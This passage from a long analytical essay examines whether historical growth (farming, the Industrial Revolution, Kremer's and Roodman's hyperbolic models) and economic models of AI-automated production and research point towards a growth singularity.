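| 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The population was growing by about 1.4% a year in the last of these periods. On Crafts and Harley's figures, output per person therefore rose by only about 0.5% a year, decades after James Watt improved the steam engine. Output per person would take about 140 years to double at that rate.

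In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell, Alexander Klein and colleagues found that output per person grew by about 0.2% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, mostly in a few bursts such as the decades after the Black Death. Between 1700 and 1870, it grew by about 0.5% a year in Britain as a whole. Output per person more than doubled in each period, but the second period was less than half as long. On this measure, England had been getting richer for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and the British growth rate after 1700 was about two and a half times the earlier English rate, a far smaller increase than the 60-fold jump in Hanson's world totals.

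Overall growth was slow at first because cotton and iron, though growing very fast, were a small part of the economy. If a modern sector makes up 5% of output and grows by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 1%, total growth is only 1.35%. After thirty years, the modern sector makes up 28% of output and total growth is about 3%, although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

Hanson's model works in the same way, so the British figures don't refute it. He expected a new mode to exist on a small scale long before it affected the total, and he suggested that the industrial mode may have begun with science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The British figures are stronger evidence against the idea that people's lives changed suddenly. Someone born in Britain in 1760 who lived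 to 70 saw new machines and fast-growing towns, but the average income rose by only about a fifth in her lifetime.

### What early economists expected

Several of the best social thinkers in Europe tried to predict the future during the early decades of industrialisation, so we can use their writings as evidence in the foresight test.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first steam engines entered service. He understood that dividing labour into small tasks makes it more productive, and that larger markets allow more division. He also suggested that American tax revenue might exceed Britain's in little more than a century, and total American output did overtake Britain's in the early 1870s. But he thought each country would eventually reach a limit to its wealth set by its soil, climate and position, and that wages and profits would then be low. He didn't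 foresee that new technology could keep raising that limit.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch* of human progress in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government. He expected longer lives, better medicine, equal rights for women and larger harvests from less land. He also considered whether population might outgrow the food supply, and predicted that people would choose to have fewer children. All of this has happened in much of the world. He was wrong to expect inequality between nations to fade, since industry at first made it far greater. He gave no dates or growth rates for his predictions.

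Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 *Essay* partly against Condorcet. In his best-known illustration, an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by the same fixed amount in each period. By 2023, 225 years later, population would have risen 512-fold and food tenfold. Instead, population rose about eightfold, and the food supply more than kept up. Naudé attributes the mistake to underestimating innovation, above all in fertiliser and international trade. He cites an estimate that nitrogen fertiliser fed 44% of the world's people by 2000. Malthus was much more accurate about the past, when better technology had mostly increased the population and hardly made people richer.

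David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected growth to end because farmers would have to use worse and worse land. Food would become more expensive, landlords would take a larger share, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He recognised that imports and better methods could delay this, but not that the delay could last two centuries. He was more perceptive about machinery. In a chapter added to the 1821 edition, he accepted that machines could harm workers, and British wages did lag behind output for the next two decades.

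The broad outlines were foreseeable, since Condorcet foresaw many of them. But a reader in 1800 had no good way of knowing that Condorcet was a better guide than Malthus, whose theory fit almost all of the available evidence. Growth was speeding up at the time, but the most rigorous economists expected it to stop.

### Why Vinge thinks that the next change would differ

In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, though he leaned towards the rise of humans as a precedent. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, explained that earlier revolutions are different in kind because, after the singularity, the most capable agents would be more intelligent than humans. By then he also thought that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be an even better precedent.

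Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a further reason Vinge gave in 2008, that early humans could change the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals. A commenter on Hanson's blog similarly counted only one singularity so far, human evolution, because it added the exchange of thoughts in words to the exchange of genes, and farming and industry replaced neither process.

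The difference in intelligence affects prediction. Smith could work out how merchants would respond to a tax because he knew what they wanted and roughly how they reasoned. A farmer from 1700 who visited a cotton mill in 1850 would have needed help to understand it, but the owner could have explained it to him. If the new agents had goals and methods that people couldn't follow, people could neither predict their behavior from their motives nor understand it through an explanation.

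Shalizi can reply that people already live among systems that nobody understands. But the Industrial Revolution produced a system that is too complex to grasp yet made up of people who understand one another, which is how economists make any progress in explaining markets. Vinge expects individual agents that no one can grasp. His argument is therefore a good reason to treat industrialisation as a poor guide to a superhuman singularity, but it depends on such agents appearing. Hanson's next growth mode doesn't need them, because he thinks machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough to produce very rapid growth.

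### The Industrial Revolution on the four tests

The Industrial Revolution passes the rate test more clearly than population growth does. World output grew by less than 0.1% a year under farming and by about 2% a year by the late 19th century. This rise took well over a century, so few people would have noticed the growth rate change from one decade to the next.

The Industrial Revolution's score for extent depends on where the transition ends. Hanson's growth mode with a 58-year doubling time, which ran from 1730 to 1903, added 3.2 doublings, or about a factor of ten. Including the growth that followed brings the total to at least 9.5 doublings, or 2.9 factors of ten. That total would meet Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold if it were a rise in intelligence. However, it includes DeLong's allowance for new goods, and most of it came after the growth rate had risen.

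Industrialisation was harder to foresee than population growth. Condorcet described much of what later happened, but the leading theories of his time predicted the opposite.

How much control people had over industrialisation depended on who and where they were. When the Luddites began to smash textile machinery in 1811, the British government protected the change by sending troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death. It could also regulate industry, and in 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills. Societies that had not industrialised had much less choice. China tried to keep out British opium and lost the war of 1839 to 1842, in which Britain used steam-powered gunboats. The Chinese government could neither stop nor steer a change that had begun in foreign workshops, even though British output per person was growing by less than 1% a year.

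## Growth since the first farmers: accelerating or stepwise?

Farming and industry each greatly raised the world's growth rate. They may have been two separate jumps, as Hanson thinks, or parts of one long acceleration that began before either. The difference matters for the comparison with a singularity. If growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger, the steady growth of the past 150 years may be a pause in that acceleration. If growth instead stays steady for long periods between occasional jumps, another jump would need its own cause.

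### Two descriptions of the same record

In the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, his side argued that the fastest growth any society has sustained is exponential, and that the world has only moved from slower growth modes to faster ones. Critics replied that a move from slow to fast growth is what people normally call acceleration. One critic also doubted that growth rose in distinct phases, because a larger and better-fed population would improve technology gradually.

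Paul Christiano gave figures for the critics' view in his comment on Felten's Princeton CITP post. He wrote that world population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. He agreed that growth can't keep speeding up forever, and that progress will almost certainly slow before it reaches any fundamental limit. He asked whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before slowing, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

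Both descriptions could fit the same data, since a growth rate that rises in steps still rises over the long run. The disagreement is mostly about what makes growth speed up. In a hyperbolic model, the size of the population or economy determines its growth rate, so growth leads to faster growth by itself. In a stepwise history, the rate may stay the same through several doublings and rise only when something new, such as farming, appears.

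### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a larger population grows faster, without an economic model to explain why. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the relationship from two assumptions. One is that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. The other, which comes from Malthus, is that for most of history better technology increased the population but hardly raised incomes.

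Let N be the population, A the level of technology and α a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land,

output = A·N^α

Because α is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output, so income per person falls as the population rises. People have growing families when income is above some subsistence level m, and the population shrinks when income is below it. The population therefore settles where income per person equals m:

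N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

It follows that

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people.

Now let c be the research output of an average person. More people means more inventions, so

growth rate of A = c·N

Putting the last two equations together gives

growth rate of N = c·N / (1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, with e = 1.

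The result doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. Suppose that each advance makes the next one harder, as in the semi-endogenous models, so that the growth rate of A is c·N / A^β. Since A rises in proportion to N^(1−α), the growth rate of the population is then proportional to

N^(1 − β(1−α))

If α is two-thirds and β is 2, the exponent is one-third. Growth still accelerates, because the number of inventors rises fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of invention. With the same α, growth would stop accelerating only if β reached 3.

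Kremer also allowed for a limit on how fast families can grow. Once technology improves faster than that limit, income per person starts to rise. When he added the modern observation that people have fewer children as they become rich, population growth in the model peaked and then declined.

### The population record

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, this relationship should not have appeared.

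The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because a few modern periods determine most of the fit. Growth rates before 1500 were so small that almost any line through zero would pass close to them. The share falls to 62% when longer periods get more weight.

A stricter check is to divide each period's growth rate by the population at the start of that period. If the growth rate were exactly proportional to population, this ratio would be the same in every period. The table shows the ratios for Kremer's figures.

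| Period | Population at start (millions) | Yearly growth | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–25,000 BCE | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 200–400 CE | 190 | 0% | 0% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1750–1800 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
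| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Christiano is right about the overall direction. The growth rate rose more than 4,000-fold between the Stone Age and the 1960s. But it reached 0.1% a year around 1000 BCE, fell back to zero in late antiquity, and took about eight more centuries to return to 0.1%.

The last column is far from constant in the early farming period. Population was growing some twenty times faster for its size than it has in modern times, which looks like a jump caused by farming. It then doubled about once every thousand years between 4000 and 1000 BCE, from 7 million to 14, 27 and 50 million. This steady doubling is exponential growth, as Thorstad's side would expect.

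The past thousand years fit the hyperbolic view much better. Apart from disasters such as the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War, growth per billion people has stayed between about 0.3% and 0.7%. Industrialisation hardly shows up in this column. On these figures, population growth in 1800 was about as fast as the 11th-century rate and the larger population would suggest.

### Regions that lost contact with each other

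Population and its growth rate have both risen over time, but so have many other things, so the correlation can't establish that more people caused faster growth. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

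He compared the regions as they were in about 1500, when European voyages had just ended their isolation. He also calculated what his model would predict, after adjusting it to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
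| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs and spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer put the probability of four inhabited regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

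Those odds assume that nothing else about a large landmass helps technology. Large continents also have more wild plant and animal species that people can domesticate, so land could matter even if the number of inventors did not. The model also underestimates the population density of the Americas, predicting less than a sixth of the actual figure. It matches the Old World's density only if population raises growth about six times as strongly as it did in Kremer's own test over time. The comparison is decent evidence that larger societies invented more, but it gives little support to any particular growth curve.

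### Roodman's model of world output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) models gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. David Roodman, a researcher at the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, preferred output to population because he thought it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. In 1990 dollars, the series begins at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

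Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such data and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. Roodman wanted the gaps to have consequences. A plague that shrinks the economy also leaves fewer people to invent things, so it slows growth for generations, while an early invention does the opposite. Informally, with x for world output, his equation is

growth rate of x = s·x^B + δ + a random shock

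The constant s sets the overall pace, and δ represents steady gains or losses that don't depend on size, such as wear and tear. The exponent B has the same role as e in the hyperbolic family, so growth tends to accelerate if B is above zero.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises the first term by about 46%. He then ran the model forward thousands of times with different random shocks. In one run that starts in 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. When the runs start from the actual output of 2019, the median is 2047, with 95% of the probability within 16 years of that date.

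This range accounts for chance events in history and uncertainty in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. It therefore can't be read as a 95% chance that anything dramatic will happen between 2031 and 2063. Roodman himself says that an infinite result conflicts with the laws of physics.

Roodman's best evidence about the equation comes from a test described in his Coefficient Giving article. He fitted the model only to data from before a given date, used it to simulate the next figure, and recorded the real figure's percentile among the simulated ones. If the model were right, these percentiles should have been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. He concluded that growth in the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth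 has been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

The gap has widened over the past seven years. His smooth curve through the data reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those figures imply that the curve should be above $130 trillion by 2026 and growing by over 8% a year. If real output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, it is now around $90 trillion.

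According to Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's model implies a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. This is easier to check than a prediction of infinite output. For that to happen, growth would have to become ten times faster within 17 years.

Roodman does not think the slowdown settles the matter, because he finds acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment in the next generation is also four times as large, so each input gains four units and triples from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold,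 to 36. Standard models avoid this result only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on it.

The explosion in this example depends on the assumption that output in every generation turns into new workers and new ideas as readily as before. In another simulation, Roodman let the growing economy use up a natural resource, and the explosion became a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which could mean a boom, a crash or both.

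### Whether ancient data can decide the question

The most detailed criticism of the smooth curve is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, which examines the claim that the economic growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history, up to the 20th century. He finds ten thousand years of economic change too complex and varied for an equation with a few constants and some random noise to describe. He argues that Kremer's regressions establish only that the growth rate has increased, which nobody disputes.

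Garfinkel listed three other patterns that could have produced the same data. Growth may have been steady within each era, as in Hanson's model. It may have surged after each breakthrough and then tailed off, so that history is a series of S-curves. Or it may have followed no simple pattern within each era and only stayed below some rough maximum. He thought this last possibility most likely. He also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming accelerated growth in different regions at different times.

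The early figures are too sparse to rule any of this out. Roodman's series has no data between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so a gradual rise and a sudden jump would look the same. Kremer's estimates before 200 BCE rest on archaeology and anthropology, not censuses. His figures for before 10,000 BCE come from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) pointed out that Deevey never published them in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no sources.

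Scholars' population estimates largely agree, but DeLong warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that this doesn't make them correct. The population and output series don't confirm each other either, because the early output figures are based on population estimates. Kremer's and Roodman's series both start their farming era with 4 million people.

Kremer answered part of this by arguing that random errors should make his relationship harder to find. If the estimate for some year is too low, a small population will seem to have grown quickly afterward. The historians who compiled most of his figures also pictured history as a series of jumps followed by standstills, so any bias they had should have worked against his finding. His argument supports the broad finding that growth rates rose, but it can't establish the shape of the rise. The steady doublings between 4000 and 1000 BCE may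 have come from historians filling in missing dates at a constant growth rate.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Christiano accepted that the data are too poor to show whether growth was already accelerating much before the Industrial Revolution. He defended the smooth curve as the simpler explanation. A model with three growth modes has a separate starting size and growth rate for each, and with that many adjustable numbers it can fit almost anything. Another participant replied that specific stories about farming and factories are more convincing than an abstract link between people and ideas. Christiano answered that historians have too many such stories, and that enough small jumps add up to a smooth rise.

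Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Strict proportionality means B = 1, but growth accelerates towards a singularity whenever B is above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't show that growth followed a smooth curve, since his model failed his own test for the 19th century. Roodman acknowledged this and found it quite plausible that acceleration comes in episodes. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

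Even so, a history of jumps could end in a singularity. If each new growth mode is many times faster than the last and ends after a similar number of doublings, the modes get shorter and shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Roodman made this point about Hanson's forecast of a mode with a doubling time of weeks. So Thorstad's side can't dismiss the long record just by describing it as a series of steps.

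Other analyses have not settled the question. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) goes furthest in arguing for a smooth curve. If output follows the simplest hyperbola, its reciprocal falls in a straight line, and the paper fits such a line to the reciprocals of Maddison's output figures from 1000 to 1955. It concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. But taking reciprocals squeezes the largest values together near zero, so even big errors in the industrial period are hard to see on the chart. Roodman's test, which does not have this weakness, found the 19th century unusual.

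*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, a 2025 journal article, fits a hyperbola to output between 700 and 2018. In its model the growth rate rises with the square root of output, so e is 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. The two results draw on similar historical statistics, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. According to the paper, it is almost impossible to estimate the date of a singularity reliably. The paper also finds that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since the late 19th century, with no sign of a hyperbola. Patent counts depend on the law as well as inventiveness, but they are one of the few direct records of new ideas.

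Roodman's paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but he had finished that version in June 2020, so it contains no newer data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, warns that, without strong assumptions about the whole curve, measurements cannot distinguish growth that is heading for a singularity from growth that is merely faster than exponential. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after could be either. The same problem applies to historical growth. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee built a model from the same ingredients as Kremer's, population and technology, in which growth speeds up forever but stays finite at every date.

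"Sustained exponential growth" therefore describes the richest countries since 1870 well, and perhaps the early farming world, but not the whole record, over which the growth rate has risen several thousandfold. The evidence favours a mixture of steps and acceleration, with a jump at farming, a roughly hyperbolic rise in population over the past thousand years, and a burst of output in the 19th century. The evidence is too weak to establish that size alone drove the increase.

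### The break around 1960

Scott Alexander dates the end of the long acceleration to 1960, which he calls the year the singularity was cancelled. He plotted the world economy's doubling time against the number of years left until 2020, both on logarithmic scales. Until about 1960, the points fell near a straight line that led to a doubling time of zero in the early 21st century, but then the doubling time stopped falling. He suggested that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with the right data would each have forecast a singularity for about the same period.

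The chart looks dramatic partly because its horizontal axis counts down to 2020. If the axis counts down to 2100 instead, the most recent points move closer together and a straight line passes close to nearly all of them. Plotting doubling times against the size of the economy avoids choosing a date, and Alexander reports that the same pattern appears. His example of the Egyptian is harder to defend, because on Kremer's figures a forecaster in 1000 BCE would have seen the population double every thousand years for three thousand years, and would probably have predicted that this rate would continue.

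Alexander's explanation of the break follows from Kremer's model. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This loop ended when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Machines then took over much of the physical work that extra people would have done, but they couldn't invent anything. Output kept growing without a matching increase in the number of inventors.

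This explains the world totals well but is less convincing for the countries that do most of the inventing, where the timing is wrong. Output per person in the United States was already growing steadily by 1870, ninety years before the supposed break. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. To explain this, Alexander's account has to include the fact that these countries kept moving more of their people into research.

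With that addition, his account agrees with the semi-endogenous models, in which steady growth needs ever more researchers. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the same models produce faster-than-exponential growth if extra output again leads to extra people.

Alexander thinks that AI could restore this link. A company with more money could run more AI workers, whose discoveries would make money to pay for even more. The workers wouldn't have to be much more intelligent than people, since slower population growth broke the loop in about 1960. But they would have to do research from beginning to end, because tractors replaced people in only part of their work and didn't keep the loop from breaking.

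If he is right, population growth since 1800 is a poor precedent for growth in AI. But the argument also weakens one of the critics' replies to Thorstad. A commenter on the forum's *Summary* of his paper called hyperbolic growth one of the more robust patterns in world history and saw nothing extraordinary in expecting it to continue. The pattern has been absent for more than half a century. Expecting it to return relies on a specific claim about AI, which ten thousand years of data can't support.

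### The long record on the four tests

The period as a whole since the first farmers passes the rate test, although the growth rate stayed flat or fell for centuries at a time and has not risen since the 1960s.

The total growth since the first farmers easily exceeds that of the earlier cases. World output was about 10,000 times larger in 1973, when its growth began to slow, than in 10,000 BCE, an increase above Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum for a singularity. But this took twelve thousand years, with an average doubling time of about nine centuries. A large total increase and a rising growth rate evidently need not produce anything that people at the time would have recognised as a singularity.

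Foresight was easy for most of this period because growth was slow. At the 0.07% a year of the fourth millennium BCE, the population grew by about 5% in a seventy-year lifetime. A farmer could expect her grandchildren to plough, harvest and bury their dead much as she did, and war or disease was far more likely than growth to prove her wrong. The acceleration became fast enough to make the future look strange only in the last few lifetimes before 1960.

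Nobody had much control over the acceleration while it lasted. No ruler governed more than a fraction of the world, and hardly anyone knew that growth was speeding up. A band of foragers could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming and outnumbering it. Population growth stopped accelerating when millions of couples chose to have fewer children, most of them without intending to change the global trend.

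## Models of an economy automated by AI

World growth stopped accelerating after richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra workers and inventors. If AI systems could do people's jobs, extra output could again pay for extra workers. In some versions of economists' growth theory, this leads only to faster exponential growth, while in others it leads to a finite-time singularity.

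### An economy with only human workers

Most of these models start from a formula for total output, Y:

Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The usual reason for assuming this is that a second factory with the same machines and number of staff should produce as much as the first.

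Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, so a country can't keep growing just by investing. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last but raises output by the same 26%, and eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines.

Better technology lets investment keep up. With a constant population and saving rate, capital ends up growing as fast as output, so

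growth rate of Y = growth rate of A + 1/3 × growth rate of Y

Output therefore grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, so technological progress of 1.33% a year gives the 2% growth seen in the richest countries.

### Workers that output can buy

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, begin with machines that can do everything people do:

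Y = A·K + B·L

A is now what one machine produces in a year, and B is what one person produces. Extra machines no longer need people to run them, so each adds as much as the last. Suppose a machine's yearly output is worth half its cost, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5% a year, and output soon grows at the same rate. That is far faster than any rich country grows today, but the rate stays constant, so the growth is exponential.

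Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy called growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept this threshold but required output to be 30% above its previous peak, so that recovery from a disaster wouldn't count. They then estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be. In their model technology never improves, and the economy spends its savings on AI workers and ordinary capital. With c for the cost of an AI worker in dollars and s for the share of output saved, growth exceeds 30% a year if

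c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

The value used for c is the cost of enough computing hardware to match a human brain. With a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, c is about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a saving rate of 20% would be enough. Many Western countries have saved that much. But a higher estimate, also plausible, makes c ten times larger, and the economy would then have to save its entire output. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

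The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of sharply rising demand on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that the world's computers could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force. Their result is therefore better evidence that very fast growth is possible in principle than that it would start soon after the first capable AI worker.

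If technology also improves, growth accelerates. Suppose each machine in the earlier example produces 2% more each year. The growth rate, before subtracting wear and tear, starts at 12.5% and doubles every 35 years. Output grows ever faster but is finite on every date, because a growth rate that rises by a constant percentage each year never becomes infinite.

Scarce land would remove even this acceleration. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources earn 5% of income and machines the rest. Each doubling of the machines then nearly doubles output, and the long-run growth rate is

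growth rate of Y = growth rate of A / 0.05

With technology improving by 1.33% a year, output would grow by about 27% a year instead of 2%, but the growth rate would stay constant.

### AI that also does research

Growth can turn hyperbolic when AI also improves technology. The semi-endogenous models described earlier have the equation

growth rate of A = θ·S / A^β

where S is research effort and β measures how quickly research gets harder. While people do the research, population limits S. If AI does it, a larger economy can pay for proportionally more research. Let K now include AI workers as well as machines, so that

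Y = A·K^d

The exponent d measures how much extra output comes from extra machines and AI workers. When output doubles, the economy can double K, which multiplies output by 2^d. It can also double its total research, which multiplies technology by 2^(1/β). Growth feeds itself if the two effects together more than double output again:

d + 1/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu took 1/β to be about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for American research. The table gives the results for three values of d.

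| d | Effect of doubling K | Effect of doubling research | Both together | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 | accelerates |
| 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 2.00 | stays constant |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.77 | slows down |

Growth can therefore become hyperbolic even though ideas get harder to find, as long as d is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think d is probably close to 1, by the same reasoning as for the second factory. They also think most existing estimates are well above 0.68. Those estimates come from economies with human workers, and d could be lower if land or energy became scarce.

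Harder research would still make the explosion more gradual, which would give people longer to notice it. When d is 1 and we ignore wear and tear, the growth rate approaches (1 + β) divided by the number of years left before the singularity. With β at about 3.1, the economy would be growing by 10% a year when the singularity was 41 years away, by 30% when it was 14 years away, and by 100% when it was 4 years away. If research got harder more slowly, with β at 1, growth wouldn't reach 30% until the singularity was less than 7 years away.

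Automating research without automating production has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek find that it may speed up growth or leave the growth rate bounded, depending on how well many researchers can work in parallel. Most of these explosive results depend on AI doing nearly all of the work in both production and research.

### The slowest task sets the pace

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automated research could in principle produce a singularity, but that growth may remain ordinary if some essential tasks are hard to improve, even when machines do nearly everything else. Similarly, if a journey consists of a two-hour drive and a two-hour flight, making the flight instantaneous would still leave the two-hour drive, and no further progress in aviation could shorten the trip.

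The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, an abundance of one task can replace the others. If it is below 1, every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and σ = 1/2, output is proportional to

1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. This has the same form as the average speed of the journey. If Y₁ rises from 2 to infinity while Y₂ stays at 2, output only doubles, from 1 to 2.

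As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still slow to produce, so the slow parts make up a larger share of the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied services whose productivity hardly rises.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output would be multiplied by

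(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then supposed that AI became infinitely productive at all the work people do at a computer, which they took to be a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by about 18%. It would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5 and more than triple if σ were 0.75.

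Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar formula and found that output would rise a hundredfold if machines did 90% of tasks almost for free and σ was 1/2. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise for the same case. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu moved everyone whose work had been automated into the remaining tenth of tasks, which then had ten times as many workers. Jones and Tonetti kept the number of workers in those tasks fixed in this exercise. That is more realistic over a few months, but over a few decades many people would change jobs.

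A hundredfold rise would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, and 12% a year if it took forty. Either way, growth would slow again once machines had taken over the 90%, unless they went on to automate the rest.

The two papers also differ on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu relied on a survey that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti point out that this elasticity differs from the one between tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by handing more tasks to machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour may therefore overstate how easily one task can substitute for another.

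### How slowly an explosion might build

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the whole process, with machines gradually taking over tasks in production and research. They first estimated from historical data that machines in American private business have improved at a given task by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have. They also estimated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving work to machines that would keep improving.

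These estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how automated they were at various dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation is half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This second simulation shows what such an economy could do, but it is already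 wrong as a forecast because it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the real American rate.

A single number, Φ, determines the long-run result when the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. It measures how strongly new ideas and automation feed back into growth. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

growth rate of output per person = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, and if Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. The first value gives long-run growth of 19% a year with a population growing by 1%. At 0.90 the result would be 9%, and a rise to just above 1 would produce a singularity, so small errors in the historical estimates can change the conclusion completely.

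For the computer case, a simplified equation puts the singularity at 1/((Φ − 1) × 0.042), or about 23 years after the start. This is the formula for the hyperbolic family, with Φ − 1 in place of e. In the full simulation, the singularity takes almost 40 years because it can't happen until machines take over the last few tasks.

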